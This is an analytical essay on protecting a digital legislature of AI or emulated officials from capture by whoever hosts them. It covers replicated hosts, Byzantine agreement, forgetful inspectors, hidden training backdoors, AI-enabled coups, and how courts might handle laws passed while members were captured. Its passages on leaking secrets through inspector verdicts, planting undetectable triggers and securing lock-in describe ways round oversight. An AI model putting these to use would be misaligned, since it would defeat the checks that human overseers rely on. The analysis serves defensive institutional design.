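No single owner looks safe, because whoever runs the computers can pause or edit the officials on them. The most promising arrangement is to run each official on several rival hosts at once and compare the results, with a separate body that can inspect every host but can't pause or edit the officials. This multiplies the cost of computing and slows down everything the hosts have to agree on. The main alternative is to make digital officials' decisions binding only after slower human institutions have approved them.

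### Six possible holders

No country has yet had to choose who would host a digital legislature, so the comparison below is based mostly on who would have the means and motive to interfere.

| Holder | Who could pause or edit members | What restrains them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive | Ministers and the officials they direct | Courts, the press, the assembly's control of spending | The assembly has to supervise the people who run it |
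| A commercial cloud | The company's engineers, and any government that can give the company orders | Its contract, its reputation, competing suppliers | The assembly taxes and regulates its own host |
| The assembly itself | Its technicians, its presiding officer and ultimately its majority | Its own rules and the courts | The majority could switch off the minority |
| Each member or party | The member's trustee or the party's leaders | They can reach only their own machines | Party leaders could edit a rebel, and small hosts are easier to break into |
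| A separate constitutional body | Its board and technicians | Fixed terms, guaranteed money, strict removal rules | Control of one board is enough |
| Several rival hosts | No host alone, but enough of them acting together | One another | Cost, delay and shared suppliers |

The executive is the most likely default, since it already runs secure data centres. Fisher argues that it also gains most from AI unless lawmakers intervene, because automation multiplies the labour it already commands. Joint rules like those that German judges won in Hesse would help if someone other than the administrators keeps the evidence. A commercial cloud provider is further from party politics, but it would have a stake in many votes, and its home government could order it to cut off an official.

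The assembly could run its own machines, as American judges partly did when they switched off monitoring software in 2001, but it may lack the staff. Fisher points out that Congress isn't an operational institution. When it created inspectors general in 1978 to report illegal activity inside federal agencies, it had no means to vet, hire and manage them, so it left that to the executive branch they were meant to watch. Self-hosting also endangers the minority, since in an assembly of 101, 51 members could vote to suspend the other 50 for "maintenance". Requiring the consent of a member's own party before that member can be paused would prevent this, as long as the technicians obeyed the rule.

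Letting each member choose a host spreads the risk without reducing it much. If each of 101 hosts has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, there is about a 64% chance that an intruder gets into at least one of them, and one is enough to reverse a 51–50 vote. The chance of six or more break-ins is below one in a thousand. A single shared host would have only a 1% chance of a break-in, but the intruder would control every vote. If parties ran the hosts, a whip who could edit members' memories would have far more power over them than any human whip has had.

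A separate constitutional body, similar to an electoral commission or a national audit office, has the least stake in the outcome of any particular vote. It would still need a board, and a captor could try to control who is appointed to it.

Owning, running and auditing can be separated. The separate body could own the contracts and the buildings, rival organisations could run the machines, and the parties could appoint the auditors. A captor would then have to win over people who answer to different authorities. Most of the benefit depends on running each official in more than one place.

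### Replicas on rival hosts

Replicas of an official start from the same state and receive the same inputs in the same order, so they should cast the same votes. If one host pauses its replica, the others carry on, and if it edits its replica, that replica's votes stop matching the rest.

The hosts first have to agree on what the official has been told. A member may react differently to a hostile amendment if they read a colleague's explanation first. A dishonest host could make honest replicas disagree just by reordering messages or changing a figure in them. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, 1982) solves this problem for generals around a city who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. Without signed messages, surviving f dishonest hosts takes at least 3f + 1 hosts in total, so it takes four to survive one dishonest host and seven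 to survive two.

Three hosts are too few to identify a dishonest one. Suppose host A receives a budget amendment and sends B a version that caps spending at 10 million and C a version that caps it at 100 million. When B and C compare what they received, B reports 10 million. C can't tell whether A sent two versions or B misreported the one it received.

With a fourth host, D, the hosts B, C and D tell each other what they heard from A, and each adopts the most common figure among its three reports. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each have two true reports and one false one, so both adopt the true figure. If A is the liar, the other three are honest and have the same three reports, so they all reach the same answer. If all three reports differ, they follow a rule fixed in advance, such as ignoring the amendment until someone sends it again.

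Digital signatures make lying harder, because a host can't deny having signed two contradictory messages. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that hosts with unforgeable signatures can reach agreement however many of them are dishonest, if honest messages always arrive within a known time. A captor who can delay the network breaks that condition. When delays have no known limit, tolerating f faulty hosts takes 3f + 1 hosts in total, even with signatures, so four is a sensible minimum. A host that is down for repairs also counts as faulty, so an assembly needs seven to survive one breakdown and one dishonest host at the same time.

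Checking a finished result takes fewer hosts. Suppose at most f hosts are dishonest, the replicas have already processed the same inputs in the same order, and an outside clerk reads all their answers. With f + 1 hosts, at least one is honest, so any false answer will be contradicted. With 2f + 1, the honest hosts are a majority, so the clerk can accept the majority answer.

| Dishonest hosts | Hosts needed to detect a false result | Hosts needed to outvote it | Hosts needed to agree on inputs |
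|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Using only two hosts is cheap, but either one can block any result by disputing it, because the clerk can't tell from the answers alone which host is lying.

The signing key needs similar protection, since any host with the whole key could forge a vote. Cryptographers can split a key into shares so that a valid signature requires, say, three hosts out of four. No host holds the complete key, and three would have to agree on how the member voted before signing.

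### Why replicas must compute identically

Comparing replicas works only if honest ones always match, and ordinary computers don't guarantee that. They round the result of each addition, so the order of adding can change the total. With three significant figures, adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because 1.004 rounds down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total of 1.008 then rounds to 1.01.

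Processors that split a long sum among thousands of small units may add the numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding in the last digit. In a language model, that difference can occasionally change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and the rest of the speech may then differ too. Two untampered replicas of an undecided member could therefore end up on opposite sides.

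To get the same answers, the hosts could fix the order of every operation and use the same random numbers. Buying identical chips makes this easier but exposes all the hosts to the same manufacturer. Whole-number arithmetic is safer because it gives the same answer on any chip, though the official would have to be a rounded version of the original model, as with Solberg's proofs. For an emulation, someone would have to check that the rounded version still behaved like the person.

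### What replicas cost

Running each official on four hosts takes four times the computing power. The fast assembly's 101 members need about 10^24 operations a second, by the rough estimate used for that assembly, so running each member on four hosts would take about 4 × 10^24 in total.

Replication protects a member's votes, but it also gives more people a chance to read the member's mind. If each of four hosts independently has a 5% chance of leaking over a parliamentary term, the chance that at least one leaks is about 19%. Each host also holds a full snapshot, so any of them could secretly run a copy of the member and practise arguments on it.

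*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, an essay on the Splitting Infinity blog, suggests a way round this. It recommends distributed computation, which avoids depending on a single server, and describes encrypted multiparty computation as an extreme version, in which the parties compute together without knowing the contents. In a simple form, three hosts could hold a minister's secret limit of 62 billion as 17, 85 and −40, which add up to 62 but reveal nothing individually. (Real systems use random shares from a very large range.) To add two secrets, each host adds its own shares. To multiply them, the hosts generally have to exchange messages, and a mind needs an enormous number of multiplications. If producing one word took 1,000 exchanges of ten milliseconds each, the member would need ten seconds of clock time per word, or almost three subjective hours at its normal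 speed.

Distance is a problem for ordinary replicas too. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the best possible delays are as follows:

| Distance between hosts | Round trip | How long it feels at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 km | 0.15 milliseconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 100 km | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds | 10 seconds |
| 6,000 km | 60 milliseconds | 1 minute |

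If the hosts had to agree on every sentence before a member could hear it, a member with hosts 1,000 kilometres apart would experience a ten-second wait for each reply. Hosts in the same city would allow normal conversation, but they would share an electricity grid, a police force and probably a flood plain. Slowing the assembly to ten times human speed would also solve the problem, because a ten-millisecond round trip would then feel like a tenth of a second.

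### Comparing states at checkpoints

Members could think at full speed if one nearby host ran the conversation and sent every input to the distant hosts, which would replay it a little later. Once a second, which is about 17 minutes of subjective time for the member, all the hosts would exchange hashes of the member's state. The member could talk freely in the meantime, but its votes and signatures would take effect only after enough hosts had confirmed the state that produced them.

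If two hosts report different hashes, they can find the step where their records first differ by comparing the state halfway through the disputed second, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With a million steps between checkpoints, this takes 20 comparisons, or a fifth of a second even at ten milliseconds each. A referee then recomputes that step to see which host was wrong. Computer scientists call this refereed delegation, and it needs only one honest host and a trusted referee.

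Fisher uses a similar check in a short story about a future president who tries to frame a rival. The evidence against the rival comes from companies run by AIs, which record the inputs and outputs of every action. An AI assigned to defend the rival uses these records to work out what the companies' AIs would have done with the information they had. The recorded actions don't match, and the defender suggests that someone outside was influencing the companies.

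The hosts should restore only the faulty replica, using the state that the honest ones agree on. If they returned the whole member to its last checkpoint, a dishonest host could cause a disagreement whenever it wanted the member to forget the last 15 minutes. Even this repair can't undo promises that an edited replica has already made to its colleagues.

Matching hashes also don't show that the replicas received true information. If all four hosts receive the same forged inspection report, the four replicas will believe it and their hashes will still match. Each host would need its own connection to the people who send reports, so that at least one host might receive the true version.

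### Inspectors that forget

Comparing replicas can't reveal a secret copy that one host runs overnight. Somebody has to inspect the machines, but a human inspector could read the members' private thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman, drawing on earlier work by Shulman and Hanson, propose a software inspector that would have full access and then forget everything except its verdict. They suggest publishing its source code so that all parties can verify how it works.

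A yes-or-no verdict can still leak information, one bit at a time. A secret key is typically 256 bits long, so a dishonest inspector that reported every hour could leak one in under eleven days. But about half of its answers would be false alarms, and an office that investigated every alarm would soon become suspicious. The inspector should also report on schedule when it finds nothing, and everyone should treat a missing report as an alarm. Otherwise the host could hide a problem by blocking the report.

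Shulman worked out a version for rival countries. Each country contributes copies of its own emulations to a joint monitoring team, which runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. All the team's members see the same sensory feeds, and each can alert the outside world independently. Their messages are public and short, to prevent hidden codes. Shulman would also regularly reset the team to a saved copy, so that no country needs to fear that the monitors will use what they learn to attack it. A legislature could build its inspection team from one mind per party, so that no party has to rely on another's honesty.

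This design doesn't address the problem that an inspector with no memory of last month can't notice a member's values shifting a little every month. The inspector could keep a sealed record that only the next copy of it can open, but that record could be stolen too. Resetting an inspector is also the same operation as rewinding an official, so a second host would have to count the inspections.

Secure chips could keep the host from tampering with the inspector. *Auditor in a box* describes a scheme in which the two sides sign a plan that lists the inputs, the steps and what the audit may reveal. They encrypt their private data for a protected area of a chip, called an enclave, which carries out the plan. The enclave can prove that it followed the plan, but not that the plan was adequate. If the plan covers only a member's weights, the audit will miss the altered notes.

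Agreeing on a plan is also harder when both sides have secrets in their software. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a report on audits in which neither the owner of an AI model nor its evaluator wants to show the other its code. The report proposes breaking each program into pieces too elementary to contain a trade secret. The hidden sections may then call only approved functions, none of which can reach the network. A supplier of AI officials might accept such terms. But there is a good case for refusing secret code altogether in public offices, because the public has a stronger claim to know how its legislators work than a company has to know how a competitor's model works.

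### Treaty bots and hidden trapdoors

The parties could also give enforcement to a machine. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AIs that two parties who distrust each other build to enforce an agreement permanently. A bot that controls the computers running the assembly's members could refuse any order to pause a member during a debate, whoever gave it.

Both parties have to trust the bot. They could build it together and make it understandable to both, but Bostrom and Shulman note that this fails if one party can hide a flaw that the other can't detect. Alternatively, the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it. That removes the risk of a flaw the less skilled party can't detect, but only if that party can build a capable bot. Bostrom and Shulman think many uses would need a bot with at least human-level general intelligence.

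In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains an AI model can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient test of its answers will find. Fisher concludes that even a government that has an AI's weights can't trust it without auditing how its makers created it, including the training data. He would use trusted AIs for these audits and have them forget what they saw if they found nothing wrong. Since someone has to vouch for the first auditor, he wants the chain of trust to begin while humans still build AI systems. He also wants several such chains, with independently built AIs auditing one another, so that one corrupt auditor doesn't compromise the whole system.

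Much enforcement doesn't need a mind, however. "Never stop this process between 9:00 and 17:00 unless three of four keyholders sign" can be written as a short program that experts from every party can read line by line. An assembly should write as many of its hosting rules as possible this way and keep treaty bots for questions that need judgement, such as whether a repair was really urgent.

### Money, electricity, removal and logs

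A government that can't pause its opponents directly might deprive them of resources. In a fictional scenario by Fisher, the president wants Congress to approve a new AI that secretly accepts unconstitutional orders. His foreign ally launches a huge cyberattack, and Congress lends the executive computing power to fight it, just as the president submits the AI for approval. He expects the audit to miss the hidden behaviour because Congress no longer has enough computing power to audit the AI properly. A million citizens then pool their own guaranteed computing power and find the hidden behaviour. The scenario shows why guaranteed computing power has to be protected during emergencies, when the temptation to borrow it is greatest. The guarantee should also be in processor time, since a fixed sum of money buys less when chips are scarce.

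The assembly's electricity supply would be harder to protect. A current Nvidia H100 performs roughly a trillion operations per joule, so 10^24 operations a second would draw about 1,000 gigawatts, around twice the average electricity use of the United States. A fast assembly of emulations therefore needs far more efficient chips. Even with a 1,000-fold improvement, each host would draw about one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and no ordinary backup generator could supply that much.

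In a power cut, the assembly could slow down. If power use falls in proportion to speed, all 101 members could run at ten times human speed on about ten megawatts, which diesel generators can supply. The law would have to require the ministers' computers to slow down too. Otherwise, cutting the assembly's power would let ministers act faster than it could respond. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* recommends spreading generation across renewables and batteries, and notes that Ukraine has relied more on renewables during the war because they are much harder to destroy than a power station.

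Whoever can dismiss the head of the hosting body can put pressure on it. The US Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), holding that the head of Congress's audit office couldn't carry out executive functions because Congress had the power to remove him. If a hosting body serves several branches, removing its head should require the consent of at least two of them. The procedure should also take weeks of clock time, because an assembly running faster than human speed could otherwise complete a lawful dismissal before any human heard of it. Removing a host is even harder, because nobody can prove that a departing host has deleted its snapshots. The remaining hosts could at least replace the old shares of the signing key so that a stolen copy of an official couldn't vote.

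Public logs would record every pause, restart, restoration, edit and reading of a snapshot. Each entry would include the hash of the one before, so nobody could change an old entry without altering all the later ones. Some entries would have to stay secret for a time, for instance if a court allowed the police to search a minister's memory. *AUDIT* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for accountability in secret court processes. Courts at different levels compute results jointly without pooling their secrets, and they can issue zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. The designers can adjust how specific each statement is. A hosting body could use such a proof to show that a judge had authorised every search this month, without naming the officials searched. A host could still act without logging it, so inspectors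 would still be necessary.

### Shared suppliers, captured auditors and soldiers

Rival hosts may be less independent than they look. Suppose an arrangement with four hosts can tolerate a captor controlling one of them but not two. If each host has an independent 5% chance of being controlled, the chance that at least two are is about 1.4%. If all four also buy from one chip maker, and there is a 2% chance that a captor controls it, the total risk rises to about 3.4%. Most of that risk comes from the supplier, so adding hosts would do little to reduce it. The assembly could reduce it more by requiring different chips, operating systems and maintenance firms, with whole-number arithmetic to keep the replicas identical. But few firms design advanced AI chips and fewer factories make them, so the hosts would probably still depend on some of the same suppliers.

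Auditors can be bribed, frightened or, if they are digital, edited. A captor gains less from controlling them if they have authority to inspect but not to pause anybody. Drawing the auditors for each inspection by lot from a large pool makes it hard to know whom to approach. The opposition should appoint some of them, because it has the strongest motive to detect government tampering with a vote. A captured auditor could still falsely report that a member had been tampered with, so one auditor's alarm should trigger only a second inspection on another host.

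This design would not stop soldiers from entering the data centres. Bostrom and Shulman want autonomous AI security and military forces to exist only under the joint supervision and control of several groups in society, with active measures against coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn about AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They recommend that developers forbid their models to help with coups, test them for secret loyalties without warning, and share strong capabilities with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and make sure that nobody commands enough of it alone to seize power. They want both the executive and the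 legislature to have the technical staff to oversee AI developers.

Most of these safeguards apply directly to a digital assembly. Its members shouldn't be secretly loyal to whoever trained them, and the robots guarding its data centres shouldn't answer to a person it is investigating. A captor needs only one administrator's password to seize an assembly that runs on a single host, but seizing one that runs on four hosts in four cities takes something closer to an armed coup, which the public can see and resist. A fifth copy in a friendly country would preserve the members' saved states if the coup succeeded, though that country's government could then read them.

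### Decisions that wait for humans

A country could make a digital official's vote advisory instead of trying to protect it. The fast assembly would debate, draft and pass bills, but none would become law until a human chamber approved it. Captors would have less to gain, and auditors would have days to inspect the members who had voted. A court that needed two weeks to rule could do so before anything took effect. Fisher's proposals are similar in that they use AI to oversee an automated executive but leave the decisions to people. In his story, Congress's AI reviews every order the president gives and passes the suspicious ones to a small committee of human senators.

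Human ratification gives up most of the advantage of speed, and the people ratifying may be unable to keep up. If the assembly passed 100 acts in each subjective year, it would pass about 270 every clock day. A human chamber that could properly study ten a day would review less than 4% of them. Members would soon approve the rest from summaries, and if an AI on the same hosts wrote them, the captor would only have to forge the summaries.

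Letting measures take effect unless humans object is quicker than requiring their approval, but it is a weaker check. Britain does this with much of its delegated legislation, which either House of Parliament can annul within about 40 days. The House of Commons last did so in 1979.

A country could save human attention for decisions that are hard to reverse. The assembly might adjust bus timetables or reorder a hospital's supplies immediately, within a fixed budget, while humans would have to approve wars, long contracts, criminal laws and changes to the assembly's own rules. Humans should also have to approve decisions about the hosts, because a captured assembly would renew its captor's contract. A captor would try to have important measures classed as routine, so any party, however small, should be able to demand human approval for a measure. Each party might get a limited number of demands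 a year, so that none could use them to halt the assembly.

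## Are digital officials easier to capture than human ones, and can a captured body be restored?

Digital officials are easier to capture than human ones if a single host runs them all, and probably harder if several independent hosts do. A briber has to approach human legislators one at a time, whereas one administrator could alter every member of a digital assembly in an afternoon. But digital officials leave exact records and, unlike corrupt humans, can be returned to an earlier state. Restoring them may be technically simple once someone discovers the capture. Deciding which saved version of each member to trust, and what to do about laws the assembly passed while captured, is harder.

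### Why capture could be easier

Suppose a captor wants to reverse a 31–70 defeat in the 101-member assembly, which means switching 20 votes. If the members are human and each has a 5% chance of reporting a bribe, the chance that at least one of the 20 reports it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The risk is higher in practice, because some members will refuse and the captor will have to approach others. If the members are digital, the captor can control the host by winning over one administrator or obtaining that administrator's password.

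Bribes and threats can also stop working. A bribed politician may ask for more money, or confess in return for immunity. A threatened one may speak up once the person making the threats is in prison. An edited official keeps voting the captor's way without further bribes or threats, and may sincerely defend those votes.

The captor can also control what members can do. Karnofsky imagines a government that reprograms the virtual environment its citizens live in, so that the software prohibits any action that would change who is in power. In the assembly, a member's motion to replace the host might never reach the order paper. A human parliament that loses control of its order paper can still meet elsewhere, as French deputies did in a tennis court in 1789.

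Speed gives the captor time to make its gains permanent before anyone outside reacts. If nobody notices the capture for ten days, members running a thousand times faster than humans live through about 27 years. In that time they could renew the host's contract, replace the auditors and rewrite the assembly's own rules. Even a rule requiring a year between two votes on a constitutional change would delay them by less than nine hours if the law counted the year in the members' time.

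### Why capture could be harder

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that keep the same goals for a very long time. Designers might eventually produce AI systems that pursue one assigned goal, they write, while most humans also care about survival, status or sex. Bribery works by offering officials something they want, so an AI official with no family, career or bank account would be hard to bribe. This depends on solving the alignment problem, how to give an AI system the goals its designers intend, which the essay treats as unsolved. An emulated official, however, would keep most of the wants of the person it was copied from.

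A captor could test copies of an official to find the official's weaknesses. The same tests could help voters, if someone they trust ran them before the official took office. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest letting copies of a person spend years in different surroundings while testers monitor their brains for signs of dishonesty. Voters can't examine a human candidate this way.

Saved copies would help investigators too. Suppose a member's view of a water contract changed once during the ten days, and the archive holds 2.88 million snapshots, one for every five subjective minutes. By interviewing saved copies and halving the remaining range each time, an investigator could find when the view changed, to within five subjective minutes, in 22 interviews. The investigator could then look up what the host was doing at that moment. In a human bribery case, investigators have to rely on diaries,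 bank statements and the suspect's own account.

Finally, computers can correct errors in a way brains can't. If a system stores a piece of data three times and trusts the majority, and each copy has an independent chance p of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that most copies are wrong is about three in a million with three copies and about one in 100 million with five. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain that the same method works for computation if several machines perform each part and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed to keep errors rare grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long calculations remain practical.

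The formula holds only if the errors are independent. That is reasonable for stray hardware faults, but an administrator with access to all three copies can make the same change to each, and the majority will then confirm it. The essay says stored values would be safe from everything except worldwide catastrophes and intelligent action, which includes deliberate capture. It also names cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised. Spare copies therefore make officials harder to capture only if different people keep them, as would be the case with replicas on rival hosts.

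### The same stability would protect a captor

Societies of fast minds would need to be much more stable than ours. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept their usual intervals but were sped up to digital timescales, nobody could expect to live out a normal human lifespan in peace. A country that suffers a coup once a century would suffer one every five weeks at 1,000 times human speed. The danger to the assembly is somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, since many would-be captors are humans who plan and break in at human speed. But quarrels among the members would run at digital speed.

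Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution could keep its goals from drifting by storing its values as one or more complete minds. When a hard question arose, it would start several fresh copies of these minds, explain the question to each in a different way, and let them argue until they agreed or a majority emerged. Copies with little experience would supervise those that had worked longer, and the institution could reset any that had drifted. The three argue that an institution that already dominated the world's economy and armies could keep pursuing its aims this way for at least millions of years. They are more confident that this is feasible than that anyone will do it.

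These methods work whether or not the values are good. Suppose the assembly's rules list the approved weights of every AI member, and all the hosts check the weights against the list each second. A member altered after the list is set will fail the check. But if a captor alters the member first and gets the altered weights onto the list, the same check will reject every attempt to restore the originals. A country would therefore have to separate its hosts and secure the list before any digital member cast a binding vote. The captor doesn't need complete control at the start. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution can increase its stability gradually, so a captor with enough control to last one day could use the 2.7 subjective years in that day to secure the next month.

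Past rulers also wanted to keep things as they were. Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* that they failed because they died, new generations replaced the old, no government could watch everyone, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Digital people need not age, and whoever runs their servers can watch everything they do. Karnofsky admits this is one of the less developed parts of his argument and is far from confident in it. Aging may also matter less than he suggests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

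Hanson thinks the argument overlooks competition. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021), he points out that emulations would do nearly all the work in their world, including building and powering the computers they run on. A ruler who erased the whole population and restored copies from generations ago would be left with workers trained for jobs that no longer existed. Hanson calls this "crazy expensive" and expects societies that did it to lose to those that didn't. He also doubts that access to emulations' minds would help a tyrant much, since rebels could talk indirectly and some enforcers would be lazy, corrupt or rebellious. But he worries about a world government, which would have no outside competitors, and about places that are very cheap to defend.

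Someone, apparently Karnofsky, replies in a comment below the post that a ruler could reset people's minds and still keep useful information such as research results. In his later essay, Karnofsky adds that competition might end, either because the first country to develop advanced AI gains the equivalent of centuries of technological progress over its rivals or because the great powers agree to divide up space.

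Hanson's objection is convincing for a whole economy but weaker for a legislature. Resetting 101 members would cost very little compared with resetting a population, and members returned to yesterday's state would be only a day out of date about their human constituents. Foreign competition would also take effect slowly. If businesses took ten years to leave a badly governed country, its captured assembly would have sat for 10,000 subjective years by then. The humans around the assembly would be a more immediate threat to a captor, because they could vote the captor's allies out of any human offices or send the police to the data centre. A captor would therefore try to control the elections and the police early.

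### Restoring the members

Suppose auditors discover on the tenth day that a host altered the values of six members on the first day. Restoring the six from snapshots taken just before the alteration would remove it completely, but would also erase 27 subjective years of experience, including everything they learned honestly. They would still know the news and their constituents, since only ten days would have passed in the outside world. But they would have no memory of 27 years of alliances and quarrels with the other 95 members, which the others would still remember.

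An AI official might lose less than an emulated one when restored. Auditors could reinstall its original weights and keep its notes, after checking the notes against other people's records. They would have to read them suspiciously, because an official with altered values will have recorded reasons that reflect those values. An emulation stores memories and values in the same connections, so it may be impossible to restore its old values without also losing its newer memories. A restored emulation would have to catch up from the public record, but at its speed, a subjective year of reading would take less than nine clock hours.

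Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive as an emulation, and that moving a mind from one computer to another need not be wrong if the mind consents. On that view, the restored member is still the person the voters chose, but with severe amnesia. People don't usually lose an elected office because they have forgotten things, though they may if they can no longer do the work.

Consent is more difficult. The altered member has lived for 27 years since the alteration and may regard restoration as its own death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. A country could ask members to agree before taking office that proof of host capture would end their tenure in favour of an earlier version. The country wouldn't have to delete the altered version. Karnofsky describes digital people who finish a task and retire to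 a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly to save money, and an altered member could do the same. It would lose its seat through no fault of its own, but that also happens to politicians who lose elections.

Somebody also has to certify that the snapshot is clean. A hash published at the time would show that nobody had changed the file since, but not that the member was unaltered when the host saved it. If auditors aren't sure when the capture began, they can use an earlier snapshot to be safe, but the member loses another 2.7 subjective years for each extra day.

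Whoever picks the snapshot also has some power over how the member will vote. With 288,000 snapshots a day to choose from, a dishonest certifier could pick one from a moment when the member had just heard a good speech for the certifier's side. The law should leave the certifier as little choice as possible. It could prescribe the last midnight snapshot before the earliest proven interference, and require copies from at least two hosts to match. A court with technical advisers from every party could make the decision, but neither the captured assembly nor the host should.

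An assembly that passes 100 acts in each subjective year would pass another 270 a day while the court deliberated. Pausing all 101 members would prevent this, and they would experience no delay. Because the power to pause members is easy to abuse, the court itself should have to order the pause, and the order should expire after a few days so that a false alarm can't close the assembly for long.

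### When the official was never entitled to the office

At the same rate, the captured assembly would have passed about 2,700 acts in ten days. A few might be contracts for the captor. Most would be ordinary, and people would already have sold houses, received benefits and opened businesses under them.

Courts in the English tradition have long faced a smaller version of this problem. Under the de facto officer doctrine, they uphold what an apparent official did for the public even if it later turns out that the official had no right to the office. For example, a couple whose registrar was invalidly appointed are still married. Courts do this because people can't check the appointment of every official they deal with. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Manitoba Language Rights Reference* (1985) refers to English cases on the doctrine that go back to the fifteenth century.

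The doctrine would fit a digital official that a captor had secretly replaced with another mind, because the replacement would only appear to hold the seat. Citizens who relied on a licence it signed could keep the licence. But the office itself has to be real. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to officials whose posts the law had never validly created. If a court decided years later that no AI could sit in parliament, the doctrine might not validate anything the AI members had done.

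It may also stop protecting official acts once people know about the capture. In a related case, the Société Franco-Manitobaine, which represents French speakers in Manitoba, argued that officials acting under the province's invalid laws would lose their de facto authority when the Supreme Court ruled. That was a party's argument, but the principle would suit a captured assembly, because nobody could claim to have relied in good faith on an act passed after the capture became public.

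A member whose values a host has edited poses a different problem, because it holds its seat lawfully and the defect is in how it came to vote. The nearest human equivalent is bribery, and courts have been reluctant to cancel laws passed through bribery. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold some 35 million acres of land very cheaply to companies that had bribed many of its members. Voters removed most of those members, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. But in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court protected later buyers who had not known about the bribes, and declined to investigate the legislators' motives. A court that followed this reasoning might uphold the water contract if the company had sold it to an innocent investor during the ten days.

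### A century of invalid laws in Manitoba

Canada has had to deal with a whole body of invalid law at once. The Manitoba Act of 1870 required the province to publish its laws in English and French. In 1890 Manitoba passed an act making English its official language and stopped publishing its laws in French. The Supreme Court struck down the 1890 act in 1979 but left open whether the laws passed only in English were valid. By then, virtually all the province's statutes and regulations were in English only (Horton 1987, *The Manitoba Language Rights Reference and the Doctrine of Mandatory and Directory Provisions*).

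In June 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada held that all of Manitoba's English-only statutes were invalid. That ruling alone would have left the province with almost no law, so the court treated the current statutes as valid for the minimum time needed to translate, re-enact and publish them. It also protected rights and obligations that people had already acquired under the invalid statutes. The court relied on the rule of law, which it treated as an unwritten principle of the constitution. It also drew on the de facto doctrine and on state necessity, the idea that a state may depart from its constitution to avoid collapse.

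For some laws, the minimum time lasted about seven years after the ruling. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket shows that the judges continued these laws' temporary validity in December 1990, and that there was an agreement in April 1992 to extend it to 15 July of that year.

Horton, a government lawyer in Yukon, thought the Supreme Court could have avoided the fiction that a law was both invalid from the beginning and in force. Courts in Australia and New Zealand had distinguished between mandatory and directory procedural rules, even in constitutional cases. Breaking either kind is unlawful, but only breaking a mandatory rule automatically makes a law void. When a directory rule is broken, a court can choose a remedy that suits the breach. The Supreme Court refused to apply this distinction to the constitution because it thought the principle too vague and convenient. Horton replied that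 the court had reached much the same result anyway.

Horton's approach seems better suited to host capture. If the constitution automatically voided every act passed under capture, altering one member could endanger every law the assembly had made since, and a captor might do it for that reason. A power to cancel particular acts would limit the damage.

The Manitoba case was also simpler in two ways. First, everyone agreed from the start that the province had breached the constitution, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies notes in *Reference re: Manitoba Language Rights*. A captor's allies would deny that any capture had happened. Second, Manitoba could fix its laws by translating them, without reconsidering their content. The captured assembly's laws might be bad, so someone would have to review what they say.

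### Sorting 2,700 acts

A review could start with the voting records. If six members were captured, the most they could have done with their own votes is switch sides. A bill that passed by 57 to 44 would still have passed by 51 to 50 without the capture, while one that passed by 56 to 45 would have failed. Bills with a margin of at least 13 could therefore stay in force until the assembly had time to review them. This test could miss some affected bills, because the six could also have misled their colleagues, as the procurement chair did with the false inspection record. If forty members shared one altered model, almost no margin would be safe.

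After the American Civil War, the US Supreme Court drew a line that would also help. In *Texas v. White*, which the Canadian judges considered, it said that the ordinary acts of Texas's rebel government, such as those protecting marriages and property transfers, should generally stand, but that acts in support of the rebellion were void. On the same principle, a country could treat the assembly's acts like this:

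| Act during the capture | Possible treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licences, benefits and registrations already issued | They stand | People relied on them honestly |
| Laws with a safe margin | They stay in force until reviewed | They would probably have passed anyway |
| Laws that depended on captured votes | They lapse after a fixed time unless the restored assembly passes them again | Sudden repeal could cause chaos |
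| Contracts and payments that benefit the captor | Void from the start | The captor knew about the capture |
| Changes to hosting, auditing or voting rules | Void from the start | They could block the restoration |

Laws that would have lapsed anyway are easy to deal with. If a fifth of the 2,700 acts depended on captured votes, the restored assembly would have 540 to reconsider. At its normal pace, that would take 5.4 subjective years, or two clock days. A human chamber that could study ten acts a day would need 54 days, but voters would have better reason to trust its review because the host had never been able to edit its members.
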